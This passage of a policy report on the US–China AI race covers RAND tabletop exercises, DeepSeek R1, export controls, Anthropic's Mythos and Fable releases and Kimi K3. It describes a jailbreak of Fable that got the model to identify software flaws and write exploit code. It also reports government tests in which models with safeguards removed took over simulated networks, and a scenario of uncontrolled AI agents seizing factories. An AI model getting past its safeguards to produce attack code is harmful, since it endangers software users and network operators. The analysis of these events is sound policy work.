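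A week later in the scenario, the committee learns that the attackers were AI agents that no one controls and that they have begun taking over factories. If the President had already moved against China, the United States would be close to war with a country whose cooperation it needed. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the confusion.

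These discussions support the objection that deterrence by sabotage could start a war if a victim blamed the wrong state. Under such a policy, a state might mistake an unexplained failure at a data centre for an attack and retaliate against a rival. Participants asked for faster ways to trace an attack and to tell an accident from a deliberate act.

### What six American discussions can show about China

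Two Moonshots is reasonable evidence of the questions American policymakers would ask and the information they would lack. If different groups repeatedly find that they lack the same information, a real committee probably would too. The exercise is weaker evidence of what such a committee would decide, because participants had two hours, worked from options RAND had prepared, and didn't have to answer to voters or Congress.

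The mix of participants also matters. Across the four runs of Robot Insurgency, current or former senior officials filled seven of the 50 places, other current or former government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33. The third run had only one participant from government. Analysts may know more about AI than most cabinet members, but they have less experience of advising a President under pressure.

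Participants may also have brought assumptions common in Washington, and Chinese leaders might start from different questions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate for good. These closely match what participants argued about under the headings of time and first-mover advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* associates the view of AI as a zero-sum contest particularly with American policymakers and think tanks.

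Two Moonshots shows almost nothing about what those leaders would do. The scenario assumes that China has decided to race, and nobody plays the officials who made that decision. The exercise therefore can't show whether they would start such a programme, whether American subsidies would make them speed up, or whether they would accept the entente that some participants wanted. Intelligence Rising at least has a Chinese team that can refuse an offer, although its players have mostly been Western.

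Talks between American and Chinese experts are a better source on these points. Brookings (2025) describes 11 rounds of dialogue on AI and national security that it had held since October 2019 with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). A CISS text reports that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is heading, and that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. This is at least a Chinese view, though experts who choose to spend years in these talks may be more cooperative than the people who would approve a $200 billion programme.

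RAND's format would also work with other participants. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used it with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played members of a cabinet. A version for former Chinese officials could reverse the roles, with participants learning of an American moonshot and then hearing a Chinese company claim to have reached AGI. Their discussions would show whether people with experience of Chinese government worry about the same three judgements, though they would still not be a forecast of Chinese policy.

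## DeepSeek R1, January 2025: a release that changed beliefs about the race

The officials in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise had to respond to a company's claim that no outsider could test. R1 was easier to judge, because DeepSeek published the model's weights on 20 January 2025 and anyone could try it. But R1's apparently low training cost, which was much harder to check, alarmed investors most.

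### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, built R1 from V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), which reduces the computation needed to run it. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains how DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful answers more likely.

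The model wrote 16 answers to each maths or coding question, and a program checked which were right. DeepSeek scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The usual method needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is likely to do. DeepSeek's method compares the answers with one another instead, which saves computing power.

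An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned in this way without any human examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its writing was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 more. It also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and published their weights too.

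R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in maths but answered fewer factual questions correctly. The prices below come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by an economist at Italy's central bank. The o1 scores are those OpenAI reported, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from China.

| Measure | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 maths problems | 79.8% | 79.2% |
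| Graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Competitive programming rating | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| Price per million tokens of output | $2.19 | $60 |

### What the $6 million paid for

The most commonly quoted training cost, about $6 million, was for V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The report stated that the total covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

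Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, calculated the same way. DeepSeek first disclosed this figure in September 2025, in a revised version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*. CTV News noted that the January version had not included it. Investors in January were therefore reacting to a cost estimate for V3.

The estimate is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to calculate that a model of V3's size should need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. Other estimates are much higher, ranging from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

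DeepSeek spent far more as a company than it did on V3's training run. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei cites unconfirmed reports that it had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. The training run used 2,048 chips for about two months. Renting 50,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $876 million, more than 150 times the cost of the run, excluding staff.

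Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and had been campaigning for stricter export controls, but his comparison of single training runs is useful. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than the best American models, a gap equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost. A model that cost an eighth as much to train as American models from a year earlier would therefore have been on trend, and he thinks V3 was on trend at best.

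DeepSeek's V3 still took far less computing time to train than some American models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips, 11 times as many as V3, for similar or worse results.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares

Share prices barely responded at first. Taboga finds that they moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outsiders had analysed R1 and data on its popularity had circulated. Over the weekend, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, which NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called the largest one-day loss of value for any American company.

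The losses fell mainly on companies that supply computing power. An index of chip makers fell 9.1 percent and the S&P 500 only 1.5 percent, while Meta, a large buyer of chips, rose 1.9 percent. This suggests that investors expected AI companies to need fewer chips. Taboga warns that companies were also reporting earnings at the time, so the release may not explain the whole fall. But nothing else that week seems large enough to explain most of it.

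V3's cost had been public for a month, so the fall followed a burst of attention more than new technical information. Amodei suspects R1 drew so much attention partly because users could see its reasoning, unlike o1's.

If investors expected demand for chips to fall, they were wrong about the following year. Taboga reports that Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later. He attributes the growth to people using much more AI as it became cheaper. R1 may have contributed, but large data-centre projects were already under way. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan, the day after DeepSeek released R1.

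### American companies and rival models

On the evening after shares fell, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive and promised better models. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* quotes him as adding, "we will pull up some releases."

OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, that week, but R1 did not cause the release. Windows Central reproduces a post from 17 January, three days before R1, in which Altman thanked outside safety testers, said the model was final and promised it in "~a couple of weeks". R1 can't have shortened that round of safety testing. R1 may have affected how OpenAI presented the model, as Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* describes o3-mini as imitating DeepSeek by showing its thinking.

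R1's effect on OpenAI's policy towards open weights is less clear. In an online Q&A on 31 January, Altman said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. According to VentureBeat, he also said that some colleagues disagreed and that changing course was not the top priority. OpenAI later released the open-weight GPT-OSS models. An expert quoted in Fortune (2025) did not see the plan to release open weights as mainly a reaction to DeepSeek, and pointed to customers who need to run models on their own machines. Taboga also counts Google's Gemma models among the American responses to R1, but Google had released the first of them in February 2024.

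Other companies were already building reasoning models. Alibaba had published a preview of one, QwQ, in 2024, and DeepSeek compared its smaller models with it. Amodei argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million could still produce large gains, so any company with a strong general model could soon have produced something like R1. Many of the reasoning models of 2025 would probably have appeared without R1, though DeepSeek's published method must have saved some developers time.

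### Adoption in China and the two governments

Chinese companies adopted R1 quickly, including some that competed with DeepSeek. In February 2025 Tencent, which had its own models, began testing R1 in WeChat's search, and Baidu said it would add R1 to its search engine. Because DeepSeek had published the weights, these companies could run R1 themselves without depending on DeepSeek's limited supply of chips. By September, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Alibaba and other Chinese companies had been publishing weights since before R1, but DeepSeek made the practice much more prominent.

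According to Taboga's figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, four American companies' closed models had 64 percent of traffic in the week of R1's release and still had 62 percent a year later. Their share then fell to 23 percent by July 2026, although their total traffic kept growing. The timing suggests that later open-weight models did more than R1 to reduce that share, at least among OpenRouter's users, who can switch models unusually easily.

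Alarm about DeepSeek strengthened the language of a race but did not produce a consistent American policy on chips. Axios reported in *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) that President Trump called R1 a "positive development" and a "wakeup call". But the main American policies of that month began before the share fall. The Biden administration published new worldwide limits on chips and model weights on 15 January, and Trump ordered the plan that became "Winning the Race" on 23 January. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the Trump administration rescinded the Biden limits in May, before most of them took effect, and put no new framework in their place.

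DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of the release, so Chinese officials had noticed the company before R1 became famous. In February he was among the business leaders who met President Xi Jinping. That invitation was more likely a response to R1, but it signalled approval rather than a decision to start a national AGI programme.

### Had export controls failed?

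The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that these controls backfired, because the shortage forced Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. V3's design offers some support for this. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100, and DeepSeek's engineers found ways to work around that limit. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) adds that export controls have seldom stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, and predicts that Chinese chip makers will narrow the gap.

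Amodei replied that R1 was a poor test of the controls. The first version of the rules allowed H800 sales, and the United States banned them only in October 2023. Nvidia has confirmed that DeepSeek received its H800s before the ban. Chips remain useful for years, so a ban constrains a company gradually, as its models come to need more chips than it already has. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", not money.

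The two sides also disagree about how efficiency affects the value of chips. Suppose American companies have ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and a new method makes every chip twice as productive. If both countries use the method, the American advantage is still tenfold, but China can build any given model sooner because it needs half as many chips. Export controls might therefore keep China behind without keeping it from any particular capability. That could satisfy a government that wants to stay ahead, but not one that wants to stop China from ever building a dangerous model.

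Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people to need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027. He hoped that strict controls would leave only the United States and its allies able to build it, rather than just giving them a modest lead.

### What happened by late 2026

In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 matched American models 7 to 10 months older. Nearly two years later, after Chinese releases that included Kimi K3 in July 2026, most estimates of the gap were between 6 and 9 months. Export controls had not widened the American lead as he had hoped, but Chinese developers had not caught up.

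China also obtained far more restricted chips than he thought likely. He had argued that smuggling a million chips might be physically difficult. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries until 16 November 2026, when the United States announced rules against it. This is strong evidence that enforcement failed, and it means that nobody has yet seen what well-enforced controls would do.

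Computing power still appears to be a constraint. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, describes reports that DeepSeek was capping free users' daily use and cutting off long conversations to save computing power. Popularity could cause such a shortage even without export controls, but more chips would relieve it. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts think the tighter rules limit supply in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips.

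*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how these effects might balance. Strict enforcement would raise the American advantage in computing power from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it would be 17 times if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only 5 times if production grew quickly. A looser policy that let Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers would leave the advantage at 5 times with slow growth and 3 times with fast growth. Strict controls therefore keep a larger lead at either rate of growth, but much of that benefit would disappear if they sped up Chinese chip making, as their critics expect.

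### Capabilities or beliefs?

R1 most helped universities, start-ups and smaller developers that did not yet have a good reasoning model, because it gave them a working method and weights they could modify. OpenAI already had o1 and had finished o3-mini, and Amodei expected American companies to achieve similar savings without copying DeepSeek. For the leading companies, R1 mainly changed estimates of how far ahead they were.

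In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that learns its lead has shrunk takes fewer precautions. Altman's promise to bring releases forward fits the first step of that mechanism, but there is no clear case of OpenAI dropping a safety measure because of R1. Altman also said OpenAI would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years", and the small gap in late 2026 suggests he was right. Investors instead concluded that the race would need fewer chips, which Nvidia's revenue soon contradicted.

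## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable, 2026: US releases and government responses

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to only about 50 organisations, whereas DeepSeek had let anyone download R1. Over the next ten weeks, the American government sought the model for its own agencies, objected when Anthropic wanted to offer it to more companies, and then barred all foreigners from using the model's successors.

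### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of the limited release. Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software would use the model to find and fix security flaws in such software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Google was also a partner, so the release did not exclude every rival.

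Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to offer models of the same class to everyone eventually, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

The danger was hacking. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic attributed this ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, which suggests that any company building a good enough coding model would soon have a model that was also good at hacking.

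The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, then ran its own trials. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

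The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Washington's first response

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the American government. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

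Mythos made that label inconvenient for the administration. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that it wanted wider access to the model when Amodei went to the White House on 17 April. By the end of the month, officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies use Mythos despite the label, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint".

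The administration took longer to set a broader policy. In May the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on frontier models, then cancelled the signing after what *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as a few last-minute calls. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some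 in the industry wanted 14. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The 30-day period ends with the release to trusted partners, not the public release. Just Security points out that those partners could then have privileged access indefinitely. Since the government helps choose the partners, the order turns Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos into a general template and gives officials a say in who benefits.

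### How Fable differs from Mythos

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for existing Mythos users.

| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April | 9 June | 9 June |
| Access | Chosen organisations | Chosen organisations | General release |
| Hacking safeguards | Limited access instead of public safeguards | Lifted for defensive work | Block risky requests |
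| Price per million tokens of output | $125, after free credits | $50 | $50 |

Fable uses classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to distill the model. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but Anthropic said the classifiers also flagged harmless requests because it had made them overly strict to release the model sooner.

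*Racing to the Precipice* does not include this kind of trade-off. In its model, a team can gain speed only by giving up safety, whereas Anthropic gave up some of its model's usefulness. Anthropic still moved quickly. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

### The dispute over Fable

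On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Their prompts got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration.

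Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much imperfection to accept in a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied that standard to every company. The government feared that hostile users would get past the safeguards. This fear had some basis, since AISI had made progress towards a much broader jailbreak in a brief test before the launch, though nobody had yet completed one.

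Most of what is known about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the problem down. But eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reports that dozens of cybersecurity leaders also questioned the government's reasons. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government would probably have demanded more if it had found a general weakness.

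More than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks, based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how hard it is to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

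The episode also made the June order less voluntary in practice. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government had used export law to take a commercial model off the market, which gives other developers a strong reason to volunteer.

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and has changed Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they block far fewer harmless requests.

### Allies and China

*Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that organisations in about 15 countries had gained access to Mythos by June. They lost that access overnight, and the approval of 26 June covered only American organisations. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, said this was the first time a government had ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality.

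Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, which would still leave it dependent on the US government. The founder of the South Korean start-up Upstage wanted his country to become as self-reliant as possible. Chinese companies offered another alternative. One of them, Z.ai, used the shutdown to advertise a new open-weight model that no government could withdraw, and Z.ai's shares rose more than 30 percent in a day. Fable was stronger than DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but it also cost about 14 times as much per output token.

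Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so Chinese organisations had no access to lose. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates an assessment by analysts at the consulting firm IDC, who feared that Chinese companies would have to find and fix flaws on their own while Glasswing's members shared their results. This disadvantage is real but smaller for open-source software, because anyone can install a fix once it is public. China is worst off between a member's discovery of a flaw and the release of the fix, and for software that only Chinese companies use.

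By August, Chinese officials feared that the United States would use Mythos as a cyber weapon. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they were preparing possible sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted first. Anthropic had presented Glasswing as a defensive project, but its announcement also called for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, which was unlikely to reassure Chinese officials. Their response is a clear example of the security dilemma.

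### Comparison with AI 2027

In AI 2027, the officials who see the unreleased Agent-2 in February 2027 are most interested in its hacking ability, which is only slightly below that of the best human hackers. Anthropic described Mythos Preview in similar terms in April 2026, ten months before that point in the scenario.

Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, claims in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario predicted "something like the fight over Fable". He quotes his own post from April 2025, in which he predicted that AI hacking would frighten people before AI-enabled biological weapons did, and that governments would come under intense pressure to intervene. Both predictions look accurate. He also expected restrictions on open-source AI, but the government restricted a closed American model, and open-weight developers benefited.

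In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, only the developers, a few dozen US officials and Chinese spies have full knowledge of Agent-2, and the British government hears nothing. Anthropic, by contrast, announced Mythos publicly, and Britain's AISI tested it within weeks. American allies knew about the model, but their main problem was that they could lose access to it at any time.

In AI 2027, the White House is mainly worried about further theft by Chinese spies, whereas the real administration was worried about what paying customers might do with a released product. The real administration was also much less friendly to the leading company than AI 2027's President is to OpenBrain.

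Mythos was less powerful than Agent-2 at speeding up AI progress, the ability that matters most to the plot. Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress, which would roughly double the speed of overall AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI help was speeding up overall progress by about 20 percent at the time of Mythos.

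### What limited access achieved

The strongest reason for withholding Mythos was to give defenders time. They had about two months before the public release of Fable, whose safeguards were meant to keep most of the dangerous capabilities from ordinary users for longer. Two months was enough to repair some serious flaws but probably not thousands, since volunteers maintain much open-source software and each repair needs checking. Anthropic also could not have kept such capabilities scarce for long by itself, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was showing exceptional hacking ability by May.

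Limited access also kept the model's outputs away from companies that might have trained on them. A Chinese commentary translated by ChinaTalk warned that if the best models stopped being public, lagging companies could not distil them and would struggle even to learn how the models solved problems. Fable's release weakened this protection. Anthropic's classifiers should catch some distillation, but there is little public evidence of how much.

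The same secrecy left Anthropic with a better research tool than its competitors had. By the time the public got Fable, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for 15 weeks. That gap is close to the four months between Agent-3 and its public version in AI 2027, though Mythos sped up research far less than Agent-3 did.

Rivals still learned what was possible, because Anthropic published test scores, examples and a price. One Chinese technology account observed that Anthropic was telling people who could not use the model exactly how strong it was. The commentary on distillation said selling access to the model was like collecting "protection money". The $100 million of free use and the 60 percent price cut in June make that comparison less convincing, but a company that can choose whom to protect has considerable power even if it charges nothing.

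Limiting access for a few months was probably justified despite these drawbacks, because a full release without safeguards would have given attackers the same tool as defenders. The way Anthropic and the US government decided who got access is much harder to justify, because they published no criteria and gave foreign hospitals and banks no way to appeal. The June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models, but it covers only American institutions.

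### Faster progress or a bigger training run?

Mythos came two months after Opus 4.6, and many people took it as a sign that AI progress was speeding up. Todd found that whether it showed a speedup depended on the measure. Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index of test results. Outsiders converted Anthropic's figures to a broader index from Epoch AI and estimated that Mythos was on the existing trend. Because both results rely on Anthropic's figures, they are not independent.

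Todd considers four explanations. The first is that Mythos was a fluke, or that Anthropic was catching up after falling behind. The second is that Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power. The third is that models have begun to learn general skills that make ever longer tasks easy, which is the assumption behind the steeper curve in AI 2027's timelines model. The fourth is that AI sped up Anthropic's research. He thinks the first two are the most plausible and largely rejects the fourth, because the models that helped build Mythos were weaker than Mythos and could not have tripled the pace of progress.

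The main evidence for a large training run is the price. Todd reports that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. If training compute normally grew fourfold a year, for instance, a fivefold increase would bring forward about 14 months of growth, so the next models should improve more slowly.

Price is a poor guide to a model's size, though, because a company can charge more for something scarce. Two months later Anthropic sold Mythos 5, which it described as comparable or somewhat stronger, for less than half the price. Either the original price included a large premium or Anthropic had quickly become much more efficient, and that gain in efficiency would be a sign of fast progress.

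AISI's later tests also suggest that a single large training run is not the whole explanation. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend. A fluke at Anthropic cannot explain OpenAI's result, though OpenAI may have done a large training run of its own.

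A newer version of Mythos Preview improved further within about a month. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it took over AISI's first network in six of ten attempts and a second network, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on the first network could easily be chance. The result on the second network is better evidence that Anthropic was still improving the model after the main training run, when its size was no longer changing.

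## Kimi K3, July 2026: an open-weight Chinese model near the frontier

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 went back on sale. Moonshot offered K3 immediately through its apps and paid API, and published the weights on 27 July. No earlier open-weight model was stronger, and K3 scored within a few points of the best American models in several widely read rankings.

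### What Moonshot released and claimed

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3, and like V3 it uses only a small part of them for each token. Moonshot estimates that K3's design and training turn computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's did. Late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on chips. Moonshot, like American companies, is therefore using unreleased models to help build the finished product.

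Most claims that K3 had caught up came from people outside Moonshot AI. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model "still trails" Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 test results Moonshot published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*.

Outside rankings were similar. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind tests by Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (the visible part of a website or app). Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) placed K3 third on an index that combines many tests. The first four rows below are Moonshot's figures and the last two are from Artificial Analysis.

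| Test | K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (long coding tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Terminal Bench (command-line work) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| FrontierSWE (difficult software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| Intelligence Index | 57 | 60 | 59 |
| Average cost per index task | $0.94 | $2.75 | $1.04 |

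Moonshot ran K3 at its highest effort setting. In at least some tests, the older Opus 4.8 answered whenever Fable refused, which may have lowered Fable's scores. None of these figures fully supports the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Investors reacted much less than they had to R1. The Nasdaq fell 1.4 percent the next day, and MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes K3 as adding to a sell-off in technology shares rather than starting one.

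### The British and American government tests

A week after the release, Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint study of K3's hacking ability. They found a much larger gap than the general rankings suggested.

In the first test, ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and tries to turn it into a working attack. The benchmark covers 41 flaws and gives credit for intermediate steps. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never reached the final and most serious step, running its own code on the target. The best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

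The second test was the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to take over in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps in AISI's April tests, so K3 was about five months behind on this measure.

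These results are preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the institutes to a few tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary criminal can't switch off Fable's safeguards, so K3 may be more useful to that criminal even though it is less capable at hacking.

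### How to measure a gap in months

A gap in months is the time between an American model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model matching it. This is hard to measure because companies release models every few months and two models rarely have the same score. scaling01 describes three ways to estimate it: count from the release of the American model that scores just above the Chinese one, count from the release of the one that scores just below it, or fit smooth trend lines to both countries' scores and measure the distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers trend lines, which depend less on when companies happen to release models.

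The size of the American lead over K3 depends on which American model is used for comparison. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the first American model to score higher, Fable 5, came out only five weeks before it. The claim that the American lead had shrunk from months to weeks, which Chow reported in July, is based on this kind of comparison. Counting from Opus 4.8, which scored 56, would give a longer gap.

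The gap lengthens again if it includes models that the public could not use. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 14 weeks before K3 and was using an early version internally 20 weeks before K3. If Mythos Preview would also have scored above 57, which is likely but unconfirmed, the gap is five weeks counting from the American public release, 14 from the announcement or 20 from first internal use. For a fair comparison, the 20-week figure would also need to use the date Moonshot first used K3 internally, which Moonshot has not disclosed.

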